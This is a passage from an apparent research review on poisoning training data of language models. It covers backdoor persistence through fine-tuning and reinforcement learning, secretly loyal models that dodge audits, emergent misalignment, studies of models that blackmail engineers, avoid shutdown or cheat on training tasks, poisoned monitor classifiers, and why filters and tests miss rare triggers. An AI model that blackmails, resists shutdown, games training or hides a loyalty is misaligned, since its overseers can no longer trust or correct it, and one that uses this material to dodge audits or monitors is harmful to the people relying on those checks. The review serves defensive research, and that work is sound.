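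### What fine-tuning removes and reinforcement learning leaves

Researchers can more easily measure how much of a backdoor survives later training if the backdoor is strong at the start. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied programming agents built on a model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier controls the whole model rather than just some web pages, but in both cases the developer inherits a backdoor without knowing it.

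Before the developer's training, the trigger worked every time. Fine-tuning on clean records of solved programming tasks cut the attack success rate to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on more programming tasks then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in a task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so the rise is six cases, and the researchers don't know what caused it.

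Fine-tuning does not always remove backdoors this well. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples, attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one set of agent tasks and 100% of the time on another. The agents had learned their backdoors from training sets in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned. The high poisoning rate alone doesn't explain the difference from Zhan and colleagues' result, because half of the examples they used to plant their backdoor contained the trigger.

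Research on forgetting may explain why reinforcement learning changed so little. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that models forgot less of their earlier knowledge when they learned a new task through reinforcement learning than through supervised fine-tuning. They forgot more the further their answers on the new task moved from the original model's answers, and reinforcement learning moved them less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker correlation (0.52) between forgetting and that distance. Both studies measured ordinary skills. If the same holds for backdoors, reinforcement learning helps to preserve them because it causes less forgetting, which is also what makes it attractive to developers.

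Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the results of the model's own attempts. If the trigger never appears during training, the model never runs the harmful command and never loses any reward for it, so this training may not remove the behavior.

A developer who suspects a backdoor could train against it without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested one way to do this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), running 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters. They planted a second backdoor whose trigger they knew, then trained the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor.

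Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of the experiments. The first survived fully in 15% and partly in 10%, and in the remaining 19% the original trigger set off the new backdoor's behaviour. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then brought the original attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. However, the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one cleaned model, even though the agent behaved normally.

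### Poison in more than one stage

In the studies described so far, the developer's own data was clean. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied an attacker who poisons two stages of post-training. They tested four chat models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made the models answer harmful requests.

Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90%. The team then tried two kinds of clean preference training. The first trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The second uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. Both brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models.

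Poison in the preference data reversed this. When 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs were poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in the smallest model after direct preference training. When training used a reward model instead, poison in either stage alone had almost no effect, but poison in both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. The smallest model remained resistant even when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Testing each stage separately would therefore have missed a serious risk, a problem Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion".

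The researchers conclude that clean preference training had only deactivated the fine-tuning backdoor. Another explanation is that the poisoned preference data prevented the backdoor from being erased. A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data, applied clean direct preference training, and then used a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, which suggests that the clean stage had removed most of it, or at least suppressed it too strongly for that amount of poison to reactivate it.

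Clean preference training worked much better here than it did for Hu and colleagues, probably because of what the preference data covered. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models to prefer safe answers to harmful requests, which directly discouraged the behaviour their backdoor produced. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of safety data, but their backdoor ran a command, and nothing in that data discouraged running commands. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also fits this explanation. Its post-training taught safe answers to harmful requests, and complying with such requests was the only one of its four planted behaviours that did not measurably persist.

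*Sleeper Agents* is a partial exception, because its adversarial training penalised the planted behaviour but did not reliably remove it. Its models had learned their backdoors from far more malicious data than an outsider is likely to get into pretraining. For the travel assistant, the pattern suggests that safety training on harmful requests would not remove the hotel owner's backdoor, but that training that rewards the assistant for checking whether hotels are open would have a better chance.

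## How poisoned data bears on other AI safety problems

A hotel owner who plants one false claim does limited harm, but Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious attack in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They say a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. This actor, the principal, could be a state, a company executive or anyone else able to tamper with a model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, sorts loyalties by how often they are active (from only when a password is given to in every conversation) and by how much the model decides for itself (from one fixed action to whatever would help the principal most). The backdoors in the earlier experiments are at the low end of both scales.

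So far, researchers have built only narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one chosen politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, at most 1% of conversations about a different politician, and at most 2.5% of conversations in which the user showed no such views.

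Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five methods, including questioning the models and writing the beginning of their answers for them. All five failed when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful combination of method and model revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts.

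This is weak evidence that an outsider could plant a loyalty through the web. The training file contained 60,237 purpose-written conversations, and Lamerton and Roger controlled the fine-tuning. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase, trained in the same way, worked every time after 896 examples. When Lamerton and Roger added ordinary conversations to reduce the poison from 12.5% to 3.125% of the data, while training on about the same amount of poison, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5–64.5% of test conversations, with no clear trend. *Phantom Transfer* comes closer to the outsider's position because it used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a liking for a country or a politician, but such a preference is much less than a loyalty.

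The people who worry most about secret loyalties are mainly concerned with attackers other than strangers who poison public web pages. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a report from a US think tank, says that simple backdoors are already feasible but that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for a loyalty that works without a trigger. In its table of attackers, *AI Integrity* lists poisoning of public datasets only for terrorists, who have little money or expertise. States can hack a developer or recruit its staff, and insiders already have access to the training data. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also names company leaders and states as the main threats, and expects them to wait until AI systems can train their own successors and pass the loyalty on. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author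 calls a rough note, warns that a secretly loyal model could help someone seize power. These are forecasts, and they give developers more reason to guard their own data and staff access than to worry about poisoned web pages.

The closest public case in a deployed model may not have involved an attacker. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, nobody planted the behaviour, so it falls outside the definition.

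### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment means a model behaves well during training or testing to protect goals it will pursue later. A backdoored model can look the same from the outside, and its trigger could be a clue that testing has ended.

Researchers use backdoors to test whether a technique detects or corrects deceptive models. For these tests they need models that they know to be deceptive, and it is hard to be sure of this when the behaviour has arisen on its own. When they plant a backdoor, they know the trigger and the behaviour, and can compare the model with a clean copy. *Sleeper Agents* used this method to show that safety training can leave hidden misbehaviour in place.

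The main objection is that planted behaviour may differ from behaviour that develops by itself. Thousands of examples that pair one signal with one response might teach a model a simple switch. A model that learned to deceive its developers without such examples would have to judge from context whether they were watching, and its deception might be linked to abilities that training continues to reward. A method that detects the planted switch might therefore miss deception that developed by itself. Lamerton and Roger mention one such method, a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes detected backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, but it remains unclear whether they would work on models trained to evade them.

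*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that planted loyalties should be easier to deal with than accidental misalignment. Defenders can repeat the attacker's procedure and study the traces it leaves. Catching an attacker also makes the next attempt harder, whereas accidental misalignment may recur in the next training run. An attacker is also unlikely to compromise every company, so models from different companies could check one another.

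These differences limit what we can learn about deceptive alignment from backdoor experiments. The experiments don't show how likely a model is to become deceptive without an attacker, and attempts to reproduce *Sleeper Agents* have had mixed results, which makes it even harder to generalise.

### Narrow training data and broad misconduct

Bad data can also change a model in ways that nobody planned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes called for enslaving humans or gave malicious advice, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known result, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance,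 the rate was 6%.

The apparent purpose of the code seems to matter more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Early stopping can therefore help developers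 who check for misalignment during training, but developers who don't suspect the data have less reason to check.

Other kinds of data can make smaller models misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

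A leading explanation is that models learn many characters from their pretraining text, including villains, and that bad fine-tuning data makes a villain's traits more prominent. Vetter and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find what had changed. Features linked to manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to talk a model out of its rules had become more active. The team then took well-behaved models and replaced their internal state *h* with

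*h* + *αf*,

where *f* is the direction of one feature and *α* sets the strength of the change. One feature alone made 62% of the largest model's answers misaligned, which was more than the harmful advice had achieved. Reducing features of this kind in misaligned models brought the rate close to 1% in the best cases.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives similar evidence. Blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding those directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment.

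If the characters come from the web, web pages about villains might be enough to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents from Dolma 3 for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and many of these were about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on versions of these pages that kept the original human-written content and tone did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When models were instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same pages as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4%, with far less incoherence. The same model had a rate of 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random pages.

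The experiment cannot separate the effects of the question-and-answer format and machine-written text. It also used web pages only to fine-tune finished chat models, so it gives little evidence about how the same pages affect pretraining. For now, the evidence for emergent misalignment mostly concerns post-training data, which fewer outsiders can reach than pretraining data.

Clean data may hide emergent misalignment without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research in which diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, made the misalignment disappear from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data, so they had a kind of backdoor that nobody had designed.

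### Web text about misbehaving AI

Emergent misalignment can arise without an attacker. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found it in a realistic setting where a model learned to cheat on its training tasks. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent. When the team trained it on documents that distinguished this kind of cheating from broader misconduct, the broader misconduct disappeared. What a model has read about cheating can therefore affect what it learns from being rewarded for cheating.

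*Alignment Pretraining* tested more broadly whether models behave worse because the web is full of stories and warnings about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. They then had the models choose between a well-behaved action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown, in 4,174 scenarios. The added documents matched the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the right-hand column.

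| Pretraining data | Harmful choice, matched scenarios | Harmful choice, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made a clear difference, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, along with stories about other hostile non-human beings, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil AI in particular were responsible. Adding stories about evil AI had only a small effect, which, unlike the benefit of the favourable documents, did not extend to the unmatched scenarios.

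After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on favourable documents made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. However, documents added only late in pretraining left lasting increases in misalignment.

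The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and they trained only one model of each kind. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more demanding test. Korbak and colleagues trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, which described either well-behaved or misbehaving AI, and then trained the models to reason. The documents still affected answers to the original scenarios, though less than before. In tests of the models as agents, average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained without the documents. None of these models had safety training. The documents also came to only 340 million tokens, so a larger or different collection might have a more lasting effect.

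In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had covered mostly chat, so in unfamiliar agent tasks the model fell back on what its pretraining text had taught it to expect of an AI. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning. Some of the Anthropic documents, unlike OpenAI's, described the particular character the model was supposed to have.

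AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than stories do. It cites an experiment in which documents saying that Claude cheats made Claude cheat more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. It also makes the dilution argument, calling any one new story "a drop in the ocean". That argument is persuasive here, since the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged 9.3% of pretraining data, and much of that was already text about AI. The stories about misbehaving AI added in that study's main pretraining stage came to about 5 billion tokens, some 12,000 times as much text as the 250 documents that plant a gibberish backdoor, so an attacker would need a very large amount of text to make a model slightly worse this way.

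### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

Developers can measure a general tendency by giving a model a few thousand prompts, but a backdoor may not appear in any of them. Suppose a share *f* of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, and the backdoor works with probability *a* when it does. The chance that *n* random prompts reveal nothing is

(1 − *af*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3/(*af*) prompts.

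If one travel question in a million mentions the hotel owner's village and the backdoor always works, testers would need 3 million questions. They would need about 166 million if the backdoor worked only 1.8% of the time, the rate Hu and colleagues measured on single tries with their largest agent and a rare trigger. Yet an assistant that answers 10 million travel questions a day would get about ten that mention the village. If the trigger is a phrase the attacker invented, *f* is zero in ordinary prompts, and testing with them will never reveal the backdoor.

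By the same formula, if a model behaves well on 300 random prompts, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves on fewer than about 1% of such prompts. This bound does not apply to prompts an attacker has chosen.

Testers can do better by guessing what an attacker would want. For a secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal under every plausible condition and comparing the results, but they warn that the number of tests quickly becomes impractical. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or up to 2,000 if every insider with access to training counts. With 1,000 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the shorter list requires 500,000 conversations and the longer one 40 million. The tester also has to judge each conversation, and the conditions tested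 may not include the one that triggers the loyalty.

### When the model can act

A travel assistant that gives a false claim about a hotel can mislead a user, and if it can also book rooms, it could spend the user's money because of that claim. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) review how risks change when models can open files, run code or make payments in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, and note that the damage may happen before a person can check.

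Agents also read web pages while they work, so strangers can influence them through both training data and live input. An attacker who has planted a backdoor with a rare trigger, like the one Hu and colleagues tested, could activate it by putting the trigger on a page the agent is likely to visit.

Someone who can get an agent to read a page can also try prompt injection, which requires no poisoning. Poisoning would help such an attacker more if developers became good at blocking injected instructions, because a trigger doesn't have to look like an instruction. Nobody has publicly documented a real attack that combined the two, so the evidence for this danger comes from separate demonstrations of its parts.

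Developers can have other models watch an agent and stop suspicious actions, but attackers can poison those models too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful content. The classifier's general reliability fell so little that ordinary adversarial testing could have missed the change.

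## What filtering can achieve as datasets grow

Developers could avoid most of these problems by removing poisoned data before training. They already discard nearly all the text they collect, and this filtering might remove the poisoned data too.

### What a pipeline throws away

Ettinger and colleagues describe every step they took to build Dolma 3. They extracted the main text of each page in 104 Common Crawl releases, from 2013 to the end of 2024, then cut down the resulting 252.6 billion documents in the steps below. The last three rows of the table are differences between the totals they report.

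| Step | What it removes | Documents removed | Share of the original pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Spam and adult sites | 2.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Length limits | Very short and very long pages | 103.4 billion | 40.4% |
| Symbol limits | Pages with too few letters or too many symbols | 56.5 billion | 22.1% |
| Repetition limits | Pages that keep repeating themselves | 32.1 billion | 12.5% |
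| Line clean-up | Pages with little left once boilerplate is gone | 7.1 billion | 2.8% |
| Language filter | Pages not in English | 6.2 billion | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with many odd sentences | 9.3 billion | 3.7% |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 25.9 billion | 10.3% |
| Near-duplicate removal | Almost identical copies | 3.0 billion | 1.2% |
| Final selection | Low-scoring and surplus pages | 6.5 billion | 2.6% |

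About 3.15 billion web documents remained, or one in 80. The share removed depends heavily on the input pages. The language filter removed roughly an eighth of the documents that reached it here, whereas the equivalent step in Graf and colleagues' work removed 60% of their pages with comments.

Most of these steps count things such as words, symbols or repeated lines, and none of them assesses the writer's intent. The final selection relies on a quality classifier, a small program trained to distinguish sample chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer. Within each of 24 topics, the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeated the highest-scoring documents up to seven times. A well-written page with a false claim could score highly and appear in the training set seven times.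 It is unclear whether seven copies of one poisoned document do as much harm as seven different ones.

Deduplication gives some protection by accident. If someone posts the same text on thousands of sites, the model trains on only one or a few copies. Deduplication has no effect on poisoned pages that differ from one another.

The way developers choose filters also gives them no reason to prefer one that removes poison. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public collection of 15 trillion tokens. Its developers chose their extraction method, deduplication and filters by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the models' test scores. A backdoor leaves ordinary test scores roughly unchanged, so models score about the same whether or not a filter removes it.

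In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked samples of code by hand from Poison Fountain, the project that serves faulty code to AI crawlers. They found made-up facts, misused software interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of them. The public curation pipeline for StarCoder2, an open coding model, still passed 93.6% of the project's samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The researchers also tested text from a crawler tarpit, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of it survived curation at first, but a trivial change of formatting raised that to 91.9%. They conclude that curation keeps documents for their format and doesn't check whether the content is correct.

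The team found that 564 documents from such tools had already reached Common Crawl and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb. Those quantities are far too small to make a large model worse in general. Ordinary code on GitHub has plenty of bugs too, and a pipeline that rejected every faulty program would have little left. The small gap between 93.6% and 95.0% is the worrying part for a defender.

### The price of a machine reader

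Screening trillions of tokens by computer is affordable. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on rented machines to apply all their rules and score the surviving text for quality. That is about 0.4% of the $2.75 million they give as the cost of training their larger model.

A filter that looked for hostile intent would probably have to be a language model, which costs more to run. When a language model reads a token, it performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the model must also work out how to adjust each parameter. If a filter with *F* parameters reads *S* tokens, and a model with *P* parameters then trains on *T* tokens, the cost of screening as a share of the cost of training is

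2*FS*/(6*PT*) = (*F*/3*P*) × (*S*/*T*).

The size of the dataset cancels out, so only *S*/*T* matters, the number of tokens the filter processes for each token the model trains on. This ratio is usually above 1 because developers screen text that they later discard. For example, the pool for Olmo 3 held 9.3 trillion tokens after deduplication, and the larger, 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.5 trillion, so *S*/*T* would be about 1.7.

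| Parameters in the filter | Screening cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | 12% |
| 32 billion | 56% |

The order of the steps also affects the cost. Deduplication cut the number of documents to a quarter, so running the filter first would cost a developer about four times as much.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing it took to remove text about dangerous biology from a training set. Building and running their filter took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. Half of that went into generating training examples for the filter, while scanning the documents took about 0.25% of training compute. A keyword search first cleared about 92% of the documents, so the classifier processed only the rest. That shortcut wouldn't work for unknown poison, because there are no known keywords to search for.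 Running the classifier on every document would have taken nearly 3% of training compute, which is still feasible.

A filter as capable as the model it protects is harder to afford. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared several ways for Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's strongest models at the time, had the highest F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

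Developers can also save money by having models read only part of each document. Ettinger and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to check the first page of each of some 156 million academic documents for private information. A smaller model then read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document, because a name and an employer are normal in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. Rules based on the two models' answers removed 4.9% of the collection. Language models can evidently make such judgements at scale when someone can tell them what to look for.

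People can't replace automated filters. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens equal about 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and one person spending a minute on each would need about 28,500 years without a break. At $15 an hour, the work would cost $3.75 billion, more than a thousand times the cost of training Olmo 3.

### How much a filter may miss

The difficulty that can grow with the dataset is accuracy. Suppose a share *q* of *N* documents is poisoned and a filter has recall *r*. It leaves (1 − *r*)*qN* poisoned documents in the training set. If 250 are enough for a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found, the developer needs

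*r* > 1 − 250/(*qN*).

The table applies this to a poison rate of one document in a million.

| Documents | Poisoned documents | Recall needed | Misses the developer can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 15 billion | 15,000 | 98.3% | 1 in 60 |
| 150 billion | 150,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 600 |

With fewer than 250 million documents, the developer would need no filter at all.

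This calculation assumes that the amount of poison grows in proportion to the dataset. If an attacker can produce only 1,000 pages and all of them are already in the smallest dataset, 75% recall is enough at every size. Most attackers probably fall between these two cases, since a larger crawl also collects more of their pages.

All the poisoned documents also have to serve the same backdoor. If 100 unrelated attackers planted the 15,000 documents in the second row, each planted only about 150, and perhaps none of them would succeed even without a filter. The requirement is strict only if a single attacker can supply one document in every million.

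The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, and more dangerous behaviours seem to need more. If the threshold were 2,500, the required recall would be 83% at 15 billion documents and 98.3% at 150 billion. With a threshold ten times higher, the dataset can be ten times larger before a filter needs the same recall. For a false claim about a subject that few people write about, the threshold could be well below 250.

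Even an imperfect filter makes an attack much harder. With 99% recall, only one poisoned document in 100 survives, so an attacker has to get 25,000 documents into the unfiltered data instead of 250. For website comments, at the odds Graf and colleagues estimated, that means trying about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. Moderators and the developer are more likely to notice an operation of that size. Once someone has recognised one poisoned document, a computer can search the rest of the corpus for others like it.

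A recall figure is an average, however, and poisoned documents from one attacker tend to resemble one another. A filter with 99% recall might catch every document from 99 kinds of attack and none from the hundredth. The attacker behind the hundredth would not need to plant any extra documents to make up for the filter. Developers therefore need to know a filter's recall on the kind of attack it catches least often.

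*TraceGuard* (2026) reports the recall of a filter that screens multimodal data, such as images with captions. On 19 poisoned datasets, recall averaged 98.4% and never fell below 90.0%. The average would just meet the table's requirement for 15 billion documents. At 90%, 1,500 of the 15,000 poisoned documents would survive, six times as many as a gibberish backdoor needs. Three other filters had average recalls of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on the same datasets. Results on text have been less encouraging. The best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried on contributed conversations had an F1 score of 0.378, although the training set had only about 5,000 examples.

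### False alarms

As poisoned documents become rarer, a larger share of the documents a filter flags are clean. Suppose 250 of 15 billion documents are poisoned, and a filter has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches about 248 of the poisoned documents but also flags 15 million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 60,000 is poisoned. Checking every flagged document for a minute each would take one person about 125 years of full-time work. If the corpus grows to 150 billion documents and the attacker adds no more poisoned ones, the filter still catches about 248 poisoned documents but flags 150 million clean ones.

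*TraceGuard* had an average false positive rate of 5.4%. At that rate, the filter would flag 810 million clean documents, and about one in 3.3 million flagged documents would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 60 million.

Given these numbers, people can't check every alarm, and an alarm is almost no evidence of an attack. Filtering is still possible, because a developer can delete everything the filter flags without checking it. Losing 5.4% of the documents matters little to a team that keeps only one in 80.

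The loss matters more if the false alarms are concentrated in certain kinds of text. If a filter misses 250 poisoned pages about a small company but deletes most of the 1,000 honest ones because they come from obscure sites, it lowers *m*, which raises *k*/(*k* + *m*) and makes the poison stronger. A filter trained mainly on English could do the same to text in a small language, and the average false positive rate would not reveal it.

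Developers may also become less willing to delete text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments with 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and several filtered versions of that pool. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered pool and the loosely filtered versions gave better results than a strictly filtered one, even after the researchers made the strictly filtered dataset about ten times larger. The pool was thousands of times smaller than a modern training set, so the result may not hold at full scale. If it does, developers who want the best model will filter less, and quality filters will provide less accidental protection against poisoning. Only 5.5% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues tested survived filtering, so removing those filters would let in about 18 times as many.

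### Removing a known subject

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest evidence that filtering can change what a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public test of related scientific knowledge, as a harmless substitute for the real information.

They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the subject. The strictest version of their filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. A milder version used a classifier to choose which of those documents to delete. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each.

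The table compares the unfiltered model with the one trained on the strictly filtered data. The first test has four answers per question and leaves out questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In the second test, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. A model that guesses at random would score 25% on both.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strictly filtered |
|---|---|---|
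| Removed subject, four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Removed subject, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The filtered models could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, so an assistant with web search would need other safeguards.

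Filtering out a known subject also seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical documents from pretraining data, and their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual tokens instead, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. More data and larger models are therefore not in themselves an obstacle to filtering.

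O'Brien and colleagues had several advantages that a developer looking for poison with an unknown trigger would lack. They had thousands of labelled papers to learn from. Scientists who write about viruses use specialised vocabulary and aren't trying to hide their subject from a filter. After training, the team could test whether the filter had worked because they knew which questions to ask.

A filter meant to keep a model from learning a subject can also miss far more documents than one meant to stop poisoning. In tests, the keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant documents. The pretraining set held 410 million documents, and a more selective version of the filter judged 0.94% of them, or 3.9 million, to be about the subject. If that count is roughly right, a filter that misses 2% leaves about 77,000 relevant documents in the data. The models still learned very little from them, perhaps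 because each one contains only a few of the facts. The same number of poisoned documents would be about 300 times as many as it takes to create a gibberish backdoor.

The keyword list's precision was only 44–58% in the tests, so about half of the documents it flagged were not about the subject. Its precision must have been lower on the web, where few pages cover the subject. Deleting so many unrelated documents still did little harm to the model's general ability, which supports the idea that developers can tolerate false alarms if they don't have to check them.

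Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic or harmful text and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can develop even after filtering. A backdoor resembles precise knowledge because it comes entirely from the attacker's documents. Deleting those documents would prevent it, if the developer could find them.

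### What the laboratories say

By August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said that they filtered pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had judged the result. In a post about the paper, O'Brien said he hadn't seen much about data filtering from developers of open models.

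That same month, Anthropic published a fuller account, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, filtering removed a third of the models' advantage over chance, without a significant loss on the other tests. They suggest that developers might also filter out papers describing how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers. Both are subjects that developers already know to look for, as is the Pravda network, which the makers of TildeOpen LLM blocked.

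Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers to filter information about weapons out of pretraining data. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on examples written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these examples. But when they used it to double-check what a small classifier had flagged in real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than one trained without any filter. They think the invented examples may have differed too much from real documents. A developer looking for unknown poison would also have to invent examples, and would have no list of questions to test whether the filter had failed.

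## Poison that looks like ordinary text

Even an expert who read every document with unlimited time and perfect attention would have trouble spotting the hotel owner's pages. An honest traveller with old information could have written a single page claiming that a village's other hotels have closed. The same error on 300 pages is suspicious, but a reader who judges each document separately won't notice the repetition.

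The hotel pages contain the false claim, but researchers have also trained models to pick up habits from text in which those habits never appear.

### Habits hidden in lists of numbers

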